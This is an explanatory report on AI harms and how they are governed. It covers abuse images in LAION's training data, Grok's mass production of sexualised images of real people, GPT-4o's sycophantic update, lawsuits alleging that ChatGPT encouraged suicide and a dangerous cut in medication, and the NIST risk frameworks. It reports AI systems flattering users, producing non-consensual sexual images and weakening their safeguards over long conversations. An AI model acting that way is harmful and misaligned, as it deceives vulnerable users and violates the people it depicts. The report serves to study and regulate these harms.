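Thiel described the group's method to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The group started with entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably explicit. It sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The group then scanned entries that resembled the confirmed ones and used a classifier to flag uncatalogued abuse images. It also compared cryptographic hashes with a list from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

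The group examined more than 32 million entries (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023). It found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*). Scaling these numbers up to the whole dataset would be misleading, because the group searched where it most expected to find abuse. But about 30% of the addresses it checked no longer worked, and Thiel guessed that the true total was two to five times what the group had found.

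It is uncertain how much the abuse images affected Stable Diffusion's output. In a passage of his report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel argues that they probably had some influence, but not necessarily a drastic one, because the model could already combine sexual activity with children. Thiel also considered repeated copies of the same picture a problem, because they could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

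LAION had tried to filter the data with keywords and an image classifier. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed every known abuse image by working with a child-protection organisation, because such organisations keep lists of hashes of these images. LAION's leaders had discussed the risk in public chats as early as 2021, according to 404 Media.

LAION withdrew the dataset as the report came out and released a cleaned version in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It had compared the old version with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material from the web, and with hashes from Thiel, then deleted 2,236 links. It also removed tens of millions of other entries that its software rated as almost certainly explicit and its keyword filters flagged as suspicious. Because the 2,236 links are mixed in with so many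 others, comparing the two versions does not reveal which ones led to abuse material.

LAION argues that 2,236 is an upper limit and that many of the links were probably dead. But that limit covers only exact copies of images its partners already knew about, so it does not rule out Thiel's higher guess. A link that was dead by 2023 may have worked when a developer downloaded the training images, so models may still have been trained on the image it led to.

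Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and recommended that sites stop distributing those without safety measures. At the end of December 2023, he knew of no site that had removed any. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had used what appeared to be such models to make explicit images of schoolchildren, and he concluded that most of the harm came from the models.

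### Grok's image editor

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. According to The Independent, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photographs of real people by giving Grok a short instruction. Many users asked it to remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the results where anyone, including the woman, could see them.

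Use of Grok surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then to 8 January, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) in the *New York Times*.

The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images made over a slightly longer period. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the full set.

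The estimates differ mainly because the centre also counted men and children, and its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Random sampling error would change the centre's total by only about 30,000 either way. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics separately found that 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing, so the broad picture is reliable.

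The estimate for sexualised images of children is less certain because the centre found only 101 in its sample. That gives a total of about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image met the legal definition. The centre's figures also count images rather than victims, because it did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish who had consented (Particle.news, *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*).

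In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation said it had seen, on a dark web forum, images of girls that it considered criminal. It said forum users claimed to have made them with Grok (Internet Watch Foundation, *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026). The link to Grok depends on those users' claims.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found soon afterwards that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis, but Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still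 on Grok's platform.

Grok's fault was common enough that a tester who uploaded a photograph and typed one of the obvious requests would probably have found it within hours, without running a huge number of tests.

### What regulators have done about Grok

Several countries blocked Grok in January, AFP reported in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia, Brazil and the United States opened investigations. Blocking a service can stop the harm quickly, but it also prevents all lawful use.

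Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such cases, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The investigation therefore covers X, which published the images, but not xAI, which built the model. Ofcom announced that it would use its own accounts to audit Grok's behaviour on X in February and March.

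On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom thinks it did, it must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the people shown had not consented.

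On 3 December, the European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, although X had built it into the network. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Her article is an opinion piece, and the Commission has not ruled on her reading of the law. But the reports are a good example of formal risk management failing at the first step, because X had a procedure, an annual deadline and a rating for each risk, but did not assess the system that caused the harm.

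### Deceptive media, exposure and persuasion

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Some of these use AI-generated or altered content in which a public figure seems to have profited from an investment. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of scam advertisements, which appeared on screens billions of times.

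Those figures cover all scam advertisements, with or without AI, and one person can account for hundreds of impressions. They show that a great many people were exposed, but not how many believed the advertisements and paid. Police or bank records of losses would be better evidence of that.

Exposure to political advertising also doesn't show whether it persuaded anyone. Spending shows how much advertising a campaign bought, and view counts show how often people may have seen it. To measure persuasion, researchers could randomly assign voters to see an AI-generated advertisement, a conventional one with the same message, or none, and compare their opinions afterwards. Without the conventional advertisement, they could not separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the message. An AI label isn't a measure of persuasion either, because voters may believe a labelled advertisement or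 ignore an unlabelled one.

Sexual fakes of politicians can do harm without persuading anyone. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, a broad category. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 had their biography or portrait shown beside a link to a nudification tool, which makes a clothed person appear naked. Such a page may not contain a fake image, but it encourages visitors to make one. Many of the remaining cases were traces in search results.

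### From training data to takedown

Developers, platforms and regulators can intervene at five points, and open weights weaken most of them.

| Intervention | What it can detect | What it misses | Limits with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Known abuse images and most explicit ones | Uncatalogued abuse, and harmful combinations of lawful images | Users can train their copy on other images |
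| Refusing prompts | Openly abusive requests | Whether the person in a photograph consented | The developer sees no requests |
| Checking output | Nudity and most sexual content | Consent, and age in doubtful cases | Only the user can run the check |
| Marking content | Images from generators that add marks | Images from all other generators | Marking depends on the user |
| Takedown | Reported images and recognisable copies | Unreported images and private copies | The model remains available |

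Filtering is easiest before training. LAION's stricter cleaned version removes about 3% of the entries, including most explicit images. This helps against harmful combinations as well as known abuse, because a model that has learned little about sexual content is less able to combine it with other content. Thiel wanted changes to datasets that went far beyond deleting a few thousand links, for instance leaving out explicit material or images of children. But OpenAI found that removing explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data made the model's bias worse.

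Consent is the hardest thing for a hosted service to check, since neither the prompt nor the photograph shows whether the person agreed. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports tests of ten nudification sites, which mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent. The testers used an AI-generated photograph to avoid violating anyone. No site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. A service that refused to undress anyone would not need to check consent, but it would also refuse the few people who want such a picture of themselves. However, when users told Grok that the person had not consented, the service already had the information it would otherwise lack.

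Checking the finished picture can catch what a prompt filter misses. Conger and colleagues sorted half a million images with two AI models, and X could have run a similar check before Grok posted anything. Such a check wrongly flags some images, so a developer has to decide how many harmless ones, such as beach pictures, it is willing to block.

Images can be marked with watermarks or signed metadata to counter deception. A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to the image itself and that matching software can detect. Signed metadata is a record, attached to the file, of how the image was made or edited, with a cryptographic signature that reveals later changes. A valid mark is good evidence of where a picture came from, but a missing mark is almost no evidence, because many generators add none and websites often drop metadata when they process an upload. Even an accurate label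 does little for a woman depicted in a sexual fake, though it may help investigators find the service that made the picture.

Takedown comes last, after people have seen the image. Platforms can use hashes to find further copies, but someone, often the victim, usually has to report the first one. Shultz and colleagues point out that most of the material is on small sites, many offshore, while Europe's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. Generators can also produce images faster than platforms remove them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts Grok's average at 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, a platform that took 48 hours to remove one image would publish about 550,000 more in the meantime.

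### Legal duties now in force

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits using such a system as well as selling it. The Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

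The ban also applies to AI systems that were not built to produce such material. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against it, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A general image editor that undresses people on request could therefore break the law too. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on guidelines for how the bans apply, so companies do not yet have a final version (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

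Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generated content also needs a machine-readable mark, which providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add. Jarovsky gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

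American law focuses on publication and removal. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Shultz and colleagues note that Britain now also has a 48-hour rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. A victim in the EU may therefore wait longer for removal, even though the EU now bans the tools themselves.

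The EU ban had little visible effect on its first morning. Mantzarlis found that people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most visited nudification sites, which together had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as open-weight, a kind that developers cannot withdraw. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. Keeping them out may reduce the number of visitors even where the sites stay online.

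Proving a breach will also take work, because the law protects identifiable people and a test with an invented face cannot show how a site treats a real one. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how sites process uploads, or giving testers legal protection to use real photographs donated by volunteers.

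## Flattery, dependence and harmful advice in long conversations

Users may not report sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of truth or their own interest. Unlike a woman who finds a sexual fake of herself, a man whose chatbot praises his plan to stop taking his medication may not realize that anything is wrong, and may give the reply a thumbs-up.

### How approval rewards agreement

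Training on human preferences can produce sycophancy because people often prefer to hear that they are right. As Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains, a reply can win raters' approval by exploiting their quirks without being any better.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these replies higher and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments measured intentions soon after a conversation, so they don't show lasting harm. But they suggest that companies that judge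 models by ratings or repeat visits will tend to select sycophantic ones.

A small change in training can be enough. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal, which covers accuracy and safety, and 0.4 on predicted user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of $w$ and the main signal has a weight of $1-w$, the totals are

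$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8 - 0.4w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The flattering reply wins once $w$ exceeds about 29%. Raising the weight from 25% to 30% therefore reverses which reply the training encourages.

### Why long conversations are harder to test

A language model predicts each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. After it has agreed with a user several times, it becomes more likely to agree again. For example, a man might complain that his sister criticised his business plan. The model might express sympathy in its first reply, agree that she is jealous in its twentieth, and help him write a message cutting her off in its sixtieth. Each reply is a mild response to the message before it, but few people who knew only the original facts would advise him to cut her off.

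Rare faults also become likely over a long conversation. If one reply in 200 encourages a dangerous belief, a tester who reads single replies will find 99.5% of them acceptable, but a conversation of 200 replies has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.995^{200}$) of containing at least one bad reply. This assumes the replies are independent, which is probably too optimistic, since one bad reply makes the next more likely.

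Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its safety rules after many more messages. In some cases, the software that should have blocked a reply underestimated how serious the content was.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that this was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

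OpenAI first explained the problem on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as the result of too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, different handling of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI did not publish the weights.

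Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI then tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone.

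OpenAI then gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update. A written criterion could have stopped it. For example, OpenAI could have required that a new version endorse users' false or harmful statements no more often than the version it replaced, and that any doubt from expert testers delay the launch until someone had measured the behaviour. OpenAI could have foreseen the need for such a criterion, because it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it.

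A short delay to run one more test would have been a minor inconvenience for OpenAI, and the change was obvious enough that the company noticed it within two days of release. Still, the importance of a vague remark is easier to see afterwards, and a company that cancelled every update over one would release very few.

OpenAI later promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even if user trials looked good and the only contrary evidence was a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned early trials with volunteers for some updates. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

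A model is harder to withdraw when people have grown attached to it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users objected so strongly that OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of problem. The company defined worrying conversations, had clinicians review the definitions and used software to look for matching conversations in real use. It also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations for each kind of problem.

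| Possible sign | Users in a week | Messages | Acceptable replies in automated tests, previous GPT-5 | Acceptable replies in automated tests, updated GPT-5 | Reduction in bad replies from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

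City AM converted the 0.07% into about 560,000 people a week. With the same number of users, 0.15% is 1.2 million. Adding the three groups would count some people twice, because one person can show several signs.

The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 400 people in every million show signs of psychosis or mania. Software that detects 80% of them, and wrongly flags one in 2,500 of everyone else, will flag 320 people correctly and about 400 wrongly. The company would then report 0.07% when the true figure was 0.04%. Missed cases lower the estimate. OpenAI warned about both kinds of error but gave no figure for either. A flagged message also doesn't establish that the person who wrote it has a mental illness.

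There are also reasons to be cautious about the test results. For psychosis and mania, unacceptable replies fell by almost 90% in the automated tests, from 73% to 8%, while clinicians found a 39% drop. The comparisons used different conversations and older models, so the gap does not prove that the automated grader was too lenient. But OpenAI wrote the definition of a good reply, trained the model to meet it and then graded the model against it. Even the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time.

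These estimates don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. Distressed people may turn to a chatbot late at night because nobody else is awake. In US surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service this large would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them. It could also be making some people worse and helping others, without changing the total. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar people who used different versions of a chatbot, or none, and compare how they fared. OpenAI gave different versions to different users when it tested the April update, but it reported only that people seemed to like the new one.

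### Experiments on loneliness and depression

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and for different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

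The differences between assigned groups, which are better evidence of cause and effect, were small and mixed. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage faded with heavy use. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether participants would have been better off without it. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

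The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy rather than general use. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave it to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms improved more in this group than among the other participants, who were on a waiting list. That is an easy comparison to beat, since people on a waiting list receive no new treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, which a service with a billion users can't do for every conversation. Still, the trial is a reason not to make chatbots refuse all conversations about mental health.

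### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his loved ones and coached him towards suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update could not have contributed. If an earlier version of GPT-4o did contribute, restoring the previous version did not solve the problem.

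*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT is a defective product because it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under strict product liability, a family must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside these rules. The families also allege negligence, which doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

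On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered that twelve cases, including the Raines', be handled together in San Francisco. In its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the Superior Court of California decided only that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling. In the petition, lawyers for several plaintiffs blamed persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability for making users dependent. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. Whether ChatGPT is a product was still unresolved then, and the court had not decided whether it caused any of the deaths.

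The newer suits allege several kinds of harm:

- **Delusions.** The estate of Suzanne Adams says that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid beliefs before he killed her and himself (Fortune (2025)). In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate case over a murder-suicide proceed alongside one in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* shows that this ruling was procedural.
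- **Medical advice.** The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- **Suicide.** The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts this, it would weaken some alternative explanations, but would not by itself prove that ChatGPT was the cause.

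Eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. Because the main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

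### Treatments for long conversations

Tests need to follow a conversation over many turns. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) counted how many rounds of pressure it took for a model to abandon its position. Across 17 models, training on preferences and instructions made sycophancy worse, while larger models and those trained to reason resisted pressure better. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability for its October 2025 models in difficult long conversations. That is encouraging, but it still allows a failure rate of up to 5%, and a prepared test cannot easily imitate months of daily use.

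In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending some conversations in which its software detects distress to slower reasoning models, and it planned to let users add trusted contacts (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). ChatGPT refers people to crisis lines, and human reviewers look at cases that may involve harm to others, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). A crisis referral takes almost no effort and may save a life. But the number of referrals doesn't show how many people called, and a referral does little good if the model keeps encouraging the user's despair.

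Limiting the length of conversations worked quickly for Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. OpenAI chose instead to give ChatGPT users gentle reminders to take a break, which they can ignore. Limiting length or memory also removes warning signs along with the accumulated flattery. For example, someone who mentions suicide in one chat may open another and ask an apparently harmless question. OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries to help its models recognise risks that become clear only over time. These currently cover self-harm and harm to others, so they may not help someone who is becoming isolated or deluded.

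Age checks can direct stronger protections to children, but children can get past a request for their date of birth by lying. Mathias Habib began using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was 13 at most. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software that estimates from a person's account and behaviour whether they are under 18. Such software will miss some children and restrict some adults, who must then give the company more personal data to prove their age. It also does not protect vulnerable adults, who brought many of the lawsuits.

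### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors.

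California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so the definition could cover a general service such as ChatGPT. Injured people can sue in California for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

The three-hour rule is easy to check but doesn't fit the problem well. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every night for months would never see the reminder. Neither law limits the rate of sycophantic or harmful replies, so an operator could follow the required procedures with a model as flattering as the one OpenAI withdrew. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but a rise in that number could mean more distress, better detection or more false alarms.

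## How frameworks turn a flaw into a decision

An operator can obey New York's and California's chatbot laws without deciding how many harmful replies are too many. Risk-management frameworks are procedures for making such decisions. They start with a flaw, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent refund rules, and end with a named person launching, repairing, restricting or withdrawing the system.

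### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST's voluntary AI RMF, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST intends Govern to cover everything an organisation does with AI, while the other three can apply to one system at a time. The hospital tool that summarises patient records shows how the four functions work together.

Under Govern, the hospital's managers turn its legal duties, its goals and the concerns of staff and patients into rules for every AI system it uses. They set the risk tolerance, decide who can switch a tool off, keep an inventory of tools and say how staff must check suppliers. For the summary tool, the tolerance might be one unnoticed allergy error a year.

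Map starts with a proposal to use a particular system. The project team writes down what the tool is for, who will read the summaries, which outside components it depends on and what could go wrong. A false allergy statement is more dangerous in an emergency department, where nobody knows the patient, than in a clinic where the same doctor has treated her for years. The team ends up with a list of risks, a first estimate of how likely and severe each one is, and enough information to decide whether to continue. Stopping now costs little because the hospital has not yet bought anything.

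Those risks then go into Measure, where testers choose a method for each of the most important ones and report the result with its uncertainty. Irigoyen and colleagues note that the result can be qualitative where no sound number exists. Testers also record what they could not measure, so that nobody assumes an unmeasured risk is zero. At the hospital, they might report that software caught 108 of 120 allergy errors, and that they had no good way to measure how carefully tired doctors read.

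In Manage, the managers compare the test results with the tolerance. They can reduce a risk, avoid it by giving up that use of the tool, transfer part of it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. The summary tool would still leave six unnoticed errors a year, six times the tolerance, so the hospital should not launch it yet. Manage produces a decision, a plan for treating and monitoring the risks, and a record of the residual risk for the people who will use the tool. Monitoring then provides new information for Map and Measure, for instance when the supplier replaces the model.

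NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so two hospitals could work through all four functions of the AI RMF, get identical test results and make opposite decisions. That flexibility is reasonable in guidance meant for banks, hospitals and film-review sites, but it lets a company follow the framework and accept almost any level of risk, provided it writes the level down. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it follows the AI RMF unless they can also see its risk tolerance and test results.

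### Twelve risks and a dated judgement

The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 gives organisations a starting list for Map. Its twelve risks are:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Weapons information or capabilities | Easier access to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
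| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that models need |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance and excessive sameness |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement, or needless distrust |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation |
| Information security | Help with cyber attacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
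| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly checked data, models or software from suppliers |

The list is a useful reminder of what to test, but none of its twelve definitions mentions sycophancy. The nearest entry is emotional entanglement, so a developer that tested every item could still have missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

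NIST also had to choose a baseline for bias. Its examples are cases where AI leaves someone worse off than they would be with no AI system. This baseline avoids the dispute over workforce figures and equal shares, but it doesn't cover a tool that helps everyone but helps speakers of some dialects much less.

The environmental entry shows why a company should check the evidence for an entry before copying it. NIST writes that training a single language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York. The figure comes from a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. The paper gives this figure for an automated search through many model designs, which takes far more computing than training one model, and it counts only one passenger's share of the emissions from those flights. NIST acknowledged that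 there was no agreed method for estimating the environmental impact of generative AI.

NIST limited the Profile to risks it had empirical evidence for and excluded speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. This kept attention on faults organisations could already test for. It also means the list becomes outdated as models improve.

The judgement on weapons is the most out of date. In 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. It added that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment. Those needs still matter, but the research described the models of that time. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. On 24 November 2026 NIST asked for public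 comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI. The draft covers how to evaluate the danger, so a developer still needs current results for its own model.

### From a listed risk to a task

The Profile connects each risk to characteristics of trustworthy AI and suggests actions under the four functions. Confabulation, for example, threatens validity and reliability. One suggested action under Measure, in the part covering these characteristics, is to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during later monitoring.

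The instruction "verify sources" is too vague to schedule. The hospital's chief pharmacist might make it specific by assigning two pharmacists to check 300 allergy statements against their source pages by 1 March and record every statement that the source contradicts. If they find any, the hospital will delay the launch until the supplier has explained and corrected the fault.

If one statement in a thousand is wrong, as in the earlier example, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing no errors. The pharmacists would need to check about 3,000 statements for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The hospital should therefore base the sample size on the error rate it will tolerate before it asks how many pages two pharmacists can read by March.

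The Profile contains more than 200 suggested actions. Most concern governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, because the working group that advised NIST concentrated on these subjects. A short list of actions for another risk therefore does not mean that the risk is small.

### Guidance, certificates and law

Other frameworks cover similar questions but differ in who has to answer them. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, objectives and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Irigoyen and colleagues list both standards as "certifiable", but auditors can certify an organisation only against ISO/IEC 42001, because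 ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements.

The EU's AI Act is a law that bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit decisions. It mainly requires disclosure for chatbots, and little or nothing for spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of these models a voluntary way to show that they comply with those rules.

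| Framework | Who acts | What they assess | Who sets the tolerance | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF and Profile | Any organisation that chooses to | A system in its setting, and the organisation's procedures | The organisation | No penalty from NIST |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation that chooses to | Risks from its AI | The organisation | No formal penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation and an outside auditor | The management system | The organisation | The auditor can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
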